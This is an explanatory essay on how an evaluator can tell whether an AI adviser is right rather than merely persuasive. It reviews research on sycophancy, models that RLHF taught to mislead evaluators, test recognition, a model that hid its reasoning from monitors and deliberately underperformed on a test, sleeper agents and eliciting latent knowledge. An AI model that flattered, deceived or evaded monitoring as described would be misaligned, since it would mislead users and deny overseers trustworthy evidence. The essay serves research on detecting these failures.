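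In the first experiment, people learnt the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 persuaded 95% of the people who had seen it get everything right, 80% of those with the mixed adviser, and 61% of those who had just seen it get all four earlier questions wrong. The conversations lasted a little over a minute on average. People's average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who had it right fell from 51% to 47%.

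The second experiment was the same except that nobody learnt the correct answers. The model convinced 90% of people when it had been right every time, 88% when it had been right half the time, and 89% when it had always been wrong.

In the third experiment, the team made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among people who got feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer when the adviser had been right so far, and 21% did when it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

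These four percentages measure whether trust follows reliability. They are not the two halves of the ratio, because the adviser was arguing for a falsehood in every case. The same rule applies to the claim "this adviser has been right so far". With feedback, people were 3.2 times as likely to follow an adviser for which that was true as one for which it was false, so an onlooker who saw someone follow an adviser would have some reason to think it had a good record. Without feedback the ratio was 0.8, which is too close to 1, given the uncertainty in the figures, for the onlooker to learn anything about the adviser's record.

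With feedback, the known record does the work. A simple rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance of another success by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. After four right answers out of four it gives 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1 that the next answer is right. After none out of four it gives odds of 1 to 5. The best estimate of what GPT-5's arguments added, from the fourth experiment, is a factor of about 1.2, which hardly matters beside either figure. (The people who trusted the good record in the third experiment were therefore reasoning sensibly. The experimenters had arranged for the record to mislead them.)

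A comparison in the third experiment supports the same conclusion. Some people had no conversation and saw only a message naming the supposedly correct answer. When given feedback, 25% of them followed a source that had been right, and 6% followed one that had been wrong. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people and bare messages persuaded 17%, but on the study's main measure Jones and colleagues found no sign that conversation made people better at telling a good adviser from a bad one.

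People sometimes followed the advice even when they noticed something was wrong. Those who had seen the bad adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them followed it on the fifth question. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong. It had been instructed to mislead them, but they rated it about equally likely that it had made mistakes.

Most of the participants were American students, nobody paid them for accuracy, and five short chats gave them little basis for trust. People with money or health at stake might be more careful. But they would also be asking about things whose outcomes take years to become known, so they would mostly be in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

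### True claims and false claims

Estimating the ratio itself requires cases in which the experimenters chose the adviser's side at random. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 convinced 76% of people when its answer was true and 82% when it was false. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows no advantage for true answers. In the fourth experiment, where people had been about 90% confident of their own answers, the newer GPT-5 convinced 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

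Pooling all four experiments suggests why the results differ. Among people who started out 50% confident, the fitted rates of persuasion are 83% for true answers and 82% for false ones, a ratio of 1.01. Among those who started out 90% confident, the rates are 77% and 60%, a ratio of about 1.3. Nearly all the change comes from people who were right to begin with. The more confident they were, the harder they were to persuade, presumably because they knew something that counted against the false argument.

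That is a problem for anyone hoping to recognise a wiser adviser by its arguments, because the ratio is closest to 1 on the questions the listener knows least about, which are the ones people most want advice on. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to what one knows well, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The fourth experiment also put human advisers in the same role. Across all conversations, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and the humans 65%. On the final question, though, the humans convinced 65% of people when their answer was true and only 33% when it was false, a ratio of 2.0 compared with GPT-5's 1.2. The gap between the two truth advantages could be due to chance, so this is only suggestive. It is more believable because human advisers who had to defend an answer they had earlier rejected succeeded 74% of the time when it was true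 and 26% when it was false. People seem to find it hard to argue for a false claim that they also believe is false, and their difficulty gives the listener some evidence. A language model instructed to argue either side may not have the same difficulty.

Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuasion. When a model's opening message flattered the person, the odds that the person ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the person had opened the conversation. Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so it may partly be a sign of a conversation that was already going well. GPT-5 also flattered much less than GPT-4.5 and still persuaded people. If flattery does work, it works like the charm in the earlier example. An adviser who is wrong can flatter just as easily as one who is right, so flattery raises both numbers in the ratio and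 brings them closer together.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) gives a second set of figures, from people who had money at stake. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with either a human persuader, whom the researchers also paid for success, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A follow-up study compared another model, DeepSeek v3, with the earlier human persuaders on the question types the two studies shared.

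The table shows the results of applying the formula to both sets of experiments. The quiz rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the other rows come from Jones and colleagues.

| Adviser | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Ratio | A 50% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, unsure listeners | 76% | 82% | 0.9 | 48% |
| GPT-5, confident listeners | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Humans, confident listeners | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 66% |
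| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 89% | 46% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Paid humans, quiz | 85% | 35% | 2.4 | 71% |
| DeepSeek v3, follow-up quiz | 92% | 35% | 2.6 | 73% |
| Paid humans, comparable quiz questions | 90% | 28% | 3.2 | 76% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans on both true and false answers, but its advantage was larger on the false ones. Being persuaded by Claude was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was true than being persuaded by a human. DeepSeek showed the same pattern.

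The quiz ratios overstate how much being persuaded counts as evidence, because they include people who would have chosen the adviser's answer anyway. Quiz takers working alone were right 70% of the time, so someone who ignored the adviser would have agreed with 70% of its true answers and 30% of its false ones, a ratio of 2.4. Claude's ratio was lower, so on average, people who ended up agreeing with Claude had less reason to be confident than if they had never consulted it.

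The changes in accuracy show this more directly. Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued for a falsehood. The human persuaders changed it by 8 points in each direction, and DeepSeek raised it by 8 and lowered it by 17 or 18. Averaged over true and false advice, quiz takers with Claude answered about 69% of questions correctly, slightly less than those who had no persuader.

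More hopefully, over the ten questions people became less willing to follow the models' false advice, while their willingness to follow true advice barely changed. After a question on which someone had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, compliance with Claude fell from 73% to 61%. Compliance with human persuaders showed no such fall, which makes it less likely that these people were simply stubborn. Jones and colleagues saw no such carry-over in the conversations without feedback. The quiz takers had a financial incentive to be accurate and answered twice as many questions. Either might explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

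### More information, faster

The questions in those experiments had known answers. The ministers' question is closer to those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which studied opinions on British policy. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Across four studies, the team analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

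The human competition was strong. Ordinary online workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than the control chat did, and the winners of a persuasion tournament shifted it by 7.2 points more. Fifty-six elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research on issues they had picked themselves. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The team then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations, and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, though this could have been due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

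The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Before that, it had been writing 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, this number very closely predicted how far opinions moved. It also predicted a conversation's effect in Hackenburg's earlier study of political persuasion, published in 2025.

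Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much of what they had read was false. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but readers apparently couldn't tell which kind they had.

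The link between the number of claims and persuasion is a correlation, and slowing the AI changed both its speed and its length, so the mechanism is still uncertain. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a given reader, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Under any of these explanations, a system could become more persuasive by adding claims, whether or not its conclusion was right. Nobody can work out the ratio for these conversations, because there is no agreed set of correct answers on British policy. But nobody can check thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour, and a minister impressed by how much the system knew would be responding to something that a mistaken system could also supply.

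The persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. In the last study, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation 7 pence above the control group's, and the AI raised it 21 pence. The shift in policy opinions mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That may be too late for a cabinet, which can cancel a barrier in an evening.

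### Losing "I don't know"

A person can also decline to reach a view. The ministers could have decided that they couldn't judge the argument, and left their odds unchanged. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people largely stop doing this when an AI system offers them an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, so that the AI model would nearly always get them wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without an AI to consult and 6% with one. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on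 screen without anyone asking for it.

One of the experiments also measured confidence. Without AI, people were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, so they judged their own accuracy fairly well. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76.

Because the advice was wrong by design, these figures show only how high the bottom half of the ratio can go when listeners know too little to resist. They also suggest that having an answer at hand can convince people, even with hardly any argument for it. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them the same for each wrong one helped a little. They consulted the AI 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%, but they still hardly ever said they didn't know.

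### Raising the ratio

Conversations with AI can also lead people towards the truth. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, from faked moon landings to plots about vaccines. People often hold these beliefs stubbornly, so this is good evidence that a model can convince people when it is right. But being persuaded by a model is evidence that it is right only if the model is less likely to persuade people when it is wrong. In 2026 Costello and other co-authors reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. One would expect both results from a powerful persuader, so a person whom such a model has talked out of a conspiracy theory needs some other reason to think it was arguing for the right side.

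The ratio rises only if false claims are harder to argue for than true ones. One question used by Jones and colleagues made the false claim unusually hard to defend. It concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and models on the false side had to argue that it reached half its tenth-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. They abandoned that position 54% of the time. Across all the questions, models gave up in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend the truth. A false claim is hard to maintain when anyone can disprove it with simple arithmetic. Advice about an estuary involves little such arithmetic, though the ministers could ask the system to state its case in a form that includes more.

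This kind of evidence may be becoming rarer. GPT-5 didn't give up once in 702 conversations. That is partly because the researchers had dropped the two questions on which the earlier model gave up most often, but probably also because GPT-5 follows instructions better.

Checking individual statements looks more promising than judging the argument as a whole. When the models defended a false answer, 94% of their conversations contained at least one false statement, compared with 7% when they defended a true answer. If an evaluator could catch every false statement and rejected any conversation that contained one, arguments for true claims would pass 93% of the time and arguments for false claims 6% of the time. Passing would multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 15, raising its probability from 50% to 94%, but the people who read the conversations got almost none of this evidence.

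Real checking would fall well short of this, because those questions had known answers, another language model did most of the labelling, and nobody catches every error. But the comparison suggests that the ministers could do better by limiting the system to a dozen claims, having staff look up each one in sources the system didn't supply, and deciding in advance how many errors would make them reject the advice. The limit makes checking possible. The experiments with the slowed-down AI show that the limit would also make the system less persuasive, although they don't show whether the system would lose more persuasiveness when wrong than when right. The ministers could also have a second system look for the errors, which is the idea behind debate.

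A system that expected such checks could try to mislead with only true statements, for instance by describing only the floods that the present wall had failed to stop. The persuaders in these experiments almost never did this, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. But nobody was checking their facts, so the persuaders had little reason to avoid false statements. Also, two researchers who independently marked conversations agreed less often about which ones contained misleading statements than about anything else they looked for.

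## Sycophancy and deception when the system shapes the evidence

In the quiz experiments, researchers told the persuaders which answer to defend, whereas a real AI adviser's recommendation to move three towns would come from its training. Training on human ratings can push the adviser's conclusions, reasons and manner towards whatever people find convincing, and an evaluator who only asks it questions has little other evidence to judge it by.

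Suppose the present sea wall is going to fail before 2040, and a system tells the finance minister that it will hold. The system could have arrived at that answer in at least three ways:

- It is *sycophantic*. The minister's question showed that she hoped the wall would hold. When the environment minister, who expects the wall to fail, asks the same system, it agrees with him too.
- It is a *mimic*. It tells both ministers that the wall will hold, because answers that called such walls sound earned approval in training. Nothing inside it represents the state of this wall.
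- It is *deceptive*. It tells both ministers that the wall will hold, but it represents the wall as failing and uses that information elsewhere. When someone asks it to choose a site for a hospital, it avoids the ground that would flood.

The ministers can catch the sycophantic system by asking the question twice and changing only the opinion that the wording implies. They don't need to know the answer, because the state of the wall doesn't depend on the asker's opinion. The mimic and the deceptive system both pass this test. Events will eventually show that both were wrong, but not why. To tell them apart, somebody needs evidence that the truth was available to the system, either from how it handles other tasks (as with the hospital) or from its internal workings. The difference matters because better information about sea walls would improve the mimic but wouldn't make the deceptive system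 more honest. A sycophantic system may also be deceptive, if it knows that its answer is wrong.

### How approval rewards seeming right

Training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), selects for answers that seem right, because raters who can't tell which answer is correct go by what they can see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when they are assertive, flattering or long. The *reward model* learns to predict the raters' choices without any data on which answers were true. It therefore gives high scores to an assertive tone as well as to accuracy, and the language model learns to produce both.

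Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much training against a reward model can magnify a small bias in the raters' choices. In a simple case, a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another, their formula becomes:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × g)

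Here g is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction, and β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose the model originally agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and raters who can't check the facts prefer the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons. In the standard model of such comparisons, g is the logarithm of the raters' odds, 60 to 40, so each unit of pressure multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5. At a pressure of 1, the trained model agrees 39% of the time. At 5 it agrees 76% of the time, and at 10 it agrees 96% of the time, even though the raters had only a mild preference for agreement.

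Shapira and colleagues note that a model changes very little if it is confident of the facts and almost never agreed with the false belief at first. This protection weakens as the pressure rises. In the same example, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time agrees 7% of the time at a pressure of 5 and 37% at a pressure of 10.

In computational experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. This should reduce sycophancy, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning other things that raters mistake for accuracy, such as invented statistics.

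### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a computer program, and a student with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers got the correct answers to the questions from people who had worked without time limits, and they checked the programs with a much larger set of tests.

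Training raised the evaluators' approval but barely changed how often the models were correct. The table gives the results for the two rewards used on the reading task and the one used for programming. The last column shows the highest possible value of the ratio from the previous section, which is a model's chance of convincing people when it is right divided by its chance when it is wrong. This value assumes that the evaluators approved every correct answer.

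| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Highest possible ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6 points | 41% → 65% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9 points | 47% → 70% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Programming, simple tests | 14 points | 30% → 48% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

The evaluators tried as hard as before, spending about as long on the trained models' answers and writing slightly more tests for their programs. But training had made the models' errors harder to catch. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, the trained model's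 program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but the evaluator recognized only the original model's program as incorrect.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models did become more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time, but a cabinet with only an afternoon to decide would also be short of time.

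In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a small model information about products in an imaginary shop and had it advise customers who wanted a particular feature. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. When the model was told that the cheapest product had the feature, it said so 88% of the time before training for customer satisfaction and 98% afterwards. When it was told that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed that the feature was there 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. Hearing this claim would have multiplied a customer's odds that the product had the feature by about 7 before training and about 1.4 afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, it claimed that the feature was there 21% of the time before training and 85% afterwards.

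Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products, and used the probabilities it gave to the options as a measure of its beliefs. They concluded that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the facts, more than it had become confused about them. By the definitions used here, at least some of its false claims were therefore deceptive, although it was trained only to please customers.

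A sceptical audience doesn't necessarily make a persuasive AI more honest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for how far they changed a listener's belief. The models became more persuasive, but they also used more false information and coercive language. After 100 steps of training, the rate of false information was 0.73 with a neutral listener and nearly 1 with a stubborn one. A listener who is hard to persuade but never checks the facts seems to reward fabrication more than a neutral listener does.

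### What users like

In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

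The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

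The users' response was weak evidence of quality because the model had been trained partly to produce it. A model would have done well in the trial whether it had become more helpful or more flattering. The expert testers were less easily pleased, or were looking for something else, so their doubts were more informative. OpenAI says it will now let such doubts block a release even when the metrics are good. This case was relatively easy because the flattery was blatant enough for the company to recognise it within a few days.

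Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such behaviour was and how it affected people. They gave 11 leading models requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

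In three experiments with 2,405 people, some participants got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict and others got advice that didn't simply take their side. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the other. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

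Two findings weaken the hope that a careful evaluator would notice sycophancy. Telling people that an answer came from an AI system instead of a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. The sycophantic answers also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so an adviser that sounded impartial while taking the user's side might do the most damage.

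### Better rated than an ethicist

People's ratings can also make a system look wise on questions that have no agreed answer. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 moral dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, the 900 raters judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no significant difference in nuance. An earlier comparison using GPT-4, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), measured how useful people found the advice.

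All of these scores measure perceived wisdom, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's title. A rating of "correct" means the rater thought the advice was correct, and the researchers had no independent check on that judgment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that people should take such studies with a grain of salt, given how difficult the column's questions are. If a dilemma is hard enough to need an ethicist, most raters will have trouble telling which answer is better.

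The model might have given better advice, or it might only have learned to write the sort that people rate highly. A study by Aharoni and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In the study, 299 American adults rated moral judgements without knowing who or what had written them. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports that they preferred GPT-4's judgements to the human ones on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, says the human judgements came from university students and attributes the preference to stylistic language.

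Cheng and colleagues' results give a more direct reason for doubt. Their participants rated advice higher when it supported people whom a large group of outsiders had judged to be in the wrong. If the outsiders were right, participants rated the worse advice higher. Dillion's raters read about other people's dilemmas, so flattery would have influenced them less, but they still had no way to check which advice was right.

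### When the system disagrees

A cabinet can't safely trust a system just because the system contradicts it, even though flattery takes the form of agreement. A wiser system would have to contradict the cabinet sometimes, because the cabinet is sometimes wrong, but a mistaken system also contradicts people who are right.

Suppose the cabinet answers yes-or-no questions and gets 80% of them right. A wise system gets 95% right, and its errors are unrelated to the cabinet's. The two will disagree on an average of 23 questions per 100. The system will be right on 19 of those and the cabinet on the other 4.

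Now suppose a second system knows nothing about the subject. It guesses what the cabinet thinks, then repeats that view in 77% of cases and says the opposite in a random 23%. It disagrees with the cabinet exactly as often as the wise system does, but it is right in only 20% of those disagreements. Overall it gets 66% of the questions right, while a pure flatterer that always repeated the cabinet's view would get 80%.

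Agreement is just as ambiguous. If the wise system agrees with the cabinet, the cabinet should become 99% confident in the shared answer. But it should stay at 80% if the flatterer agrees, because a flatterer's agreement, like that of the guru's followers, adds no evidence.

If the cabinet marked answers correct whenever it agreed with them, the wise system would score 77% and the flatterer 100%. The cabinet would mark the wise system's 19 valuable corrections as errors, and training on those marks would select the flatterer. The wise system could improve its score by explaining itself well enough to change the cabinet's mind, but the mistaken system could do the same by arguing well. Developers could instead reward disagreement, but this might only produce more systems like the random contrarian.

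Unlike the contrarian, the wise system disagrees with the cabinet mostly on questions the cabinet got wrong, and only an independent check can show which questions those were.

### Tests that the system can recognise

Checks on past questions support trust in new answers only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. A system that can tell when people are testing it could be accurate and candid in tests and behave differently in real use. It might do this to pursue a goal of its own, or just because training rewarded different behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

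A clean test record is much weaker evidence of honesty if the system can recognise tests. As a rough illustration, suppose a deceptive system misleads people in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and evaluators give it 100 tests that would expose any attempt. If it can't recognise tests, it has only a 0.6% chance of a clean record. An honest system always has a clean record, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the system is honest by about 170. An evaluator who began at even odds should end up 99% confident that it is honest. If the deceptive system recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, its chance of a clean record rises to 61%. The multiplier then falls to about 1.7, and the same evaluator should end up only 62% confident. Running more tests of the same kind would help only to the extent that the system failed to recognise some of them.

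Models can recognise tests to some degree. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify tests of its alignment (whether a model pursues the ends its developers intend) and often understood what a test was for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the best probe for each model ranked the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore represented some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but this might have been something incidental, such as the neater wording of test questions, and the result doesn't show that it changed their behaviour.

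The same study reports that this problem has already led an outside evaluator to withhold a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned so often in its reasoning that it might be in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

The evaluator knew this only because the model had written it down. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it for signs that the model has noticed it is being tested or is planning to mislead someone. As the first section noted, this reasoning may be unfaithful, so finding no bad signs is weaker evidence than finding some. The reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in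 its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately underperformed on a test.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Astra may well behave better, but a model whose misbehaviour was harder to see would also receive fewer flags, so an evaluator can't interpret the drop without knowing how much the monitors missed. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond examining written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts worried about a new design technique in Astra because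 they expected other companies to take it further and eventually build models whose reasoning nobody could read.

### Finding out what the system knows

Evaluators could avoid depending on what a system reports if they could find out what information it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses an example to explain why this is difficult. An AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and people watch through a camera. The system chooses among complicated plans by predicting what the camera will show. Some plans protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a picture of a diamond. People watching the predicted video would approve both kinds of plan.

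To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent that someone is going to tamper with the camera. So the developers add a *reporter*, a part of the system that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases people can't follow.

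This training could produce two very different reporters. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that instead. When people can see what happened, the two give the same answers, so the training can't distinguish them. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

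Human labelling mistakes make matters worse. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the direct translator's answers will differ from those 20 labels, while a perfect human simulator's will match all 1,000. Training would then favour the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a joking example in which someone asks a language model for a superintelligent insight and it blames everything on the questioner's opponents, because the questioner is most likely to believe that.

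Many proposed solutions fail because a human simulator can adapt to them. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator might ignore most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that the simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the things a person might believe after seeing the video. Its answers would then vary with the state but still contain no information about the diamond. Good answers on the cases people can check therefore don't rule out a human simulator, though this argument doesn't show that training will produce one.

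The same difficulty affects probes. A probe trained to separate statements that people consider true from those they consider false may pick up the model's representation of the truth or of what people believe. High accuracy on those statements fits either explanation. Liang and colleagues partly avoided the problem by giving their model the facts about each product, so they knew what information it had. But they measured its beliefs by its answers to multiple-choice questions, which are still outputs. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the model's claims and those beliefs. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs, and one near 0 means that they follow the beliefs or consistently reverse them. Because the index summarises many claims at once, it would miss a system that lied about one important matter and was honest about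 a thousand ordinary ones.

A probe that detects one sort of deception may also miss another. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. On models trained for approval, the same method did little better than chance at identifying incorrect programs. Perhaps the sleeper agent represented that it was writing a bad program, while the approval-trained model had only learned to write programs that people accept. If so, there was no hidden knowledge for the probe to find.

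A probe that finds no deception may have missed it, or the system may be mistaken without being deceptive. A positive result is more useful, especially if researchers can change the representation the probe found and see the system's answers change as expected. That would be good evidence that the system uses the representation, though the representation could still be about what people believe rather than what is true.

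To separate the two, researchers need questions that people got wrong and whose errors were later discovered. Wen's reading task provides some, because hurried evaluators often accepted answers that people with unlimited time rejected. If a probe's results matched the judgments of the more careful readers, it would be tracking something better than a hurried reader's opinion, though perhaps only a careful reader's. For the ministers, the most informative cases would be old sea walls that every engineer approved and that then failed. Researchers would have to use walls whose failures were absent from the model's training data, and check whether the probe indicated failure when the engineers' reports did not.

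## Tests by prediction, outcome and track record

Old sea walls make good test cases because each one either held or failed, whatever anyone had argued beforehand. The ministers can also check forecasts, like the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example, without following the adviser's reasoning. A merely persuasive system would often convince the ministers, but it would rarely forecast a whole winter of surges better than the hydrologists.

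### Sealing the forecasts

There are other ways to get a good record without knowing much, so a sound test has to rule them out. It might go like this:

1. Someone other than the system and its developer chooses the questions and writes down exactly what will count as each answer.
2. The system gives a probability for every question, and a third party stores these forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.
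3. Nobody who could affect the outcomes sees the forecasts until afterwards.
4. The best available human forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, and neither side sees the other's answers.
5. The evaluator scores every forecast and treats a skipped question as a forecast of 50%.

If a system could choose its own questions, it could stick to easy ones. If it could see the experts' answers, it could copy them. The last step matters because some forecasters will build impressive records by luck if enough of them try. If 1,024 systems each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right, and its developer is the one most likely to advertise the result.

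The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs tournaments called FutureEval that come close to this design. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems, or bots, forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also ranked the bots by total score instead of average score, so that a bot could not win by doing well on only a few questions. Two bots with top-five averages answered only 51 and 137 questions, and they finished 41st and 21st.

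### Forecasts that change what they predict

An influential AI adviser can make its own forecasts come true. Suppose it predicts that a low-lying town will lose a fifth of its people within five years, and the government publishes the prediction. Banks stop lending on houses there, the supermarket closes, and families leave. If such a town has a 50% chance of shrinking that much without the prediction and a 90% chance with it, an adviser that predicts decline for every such town will be right about 90% of the time, even if it knows nothing about any of them.

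An adviser's influence can also make its good advice look wrong. If the system warns that the wall will probably fail and the ministers repair it in time, the wall holds and the forecast counts as a mistake. Developers who trained a system on scores like these would reward self-fulfilling predictions and penalise useful warnings, even without intending to.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, customers of the British company Mantic already use its AI forecasts when trading, and Mantic has also worked for the British government. If enough traders act on a price forecast, their trades will move the price.

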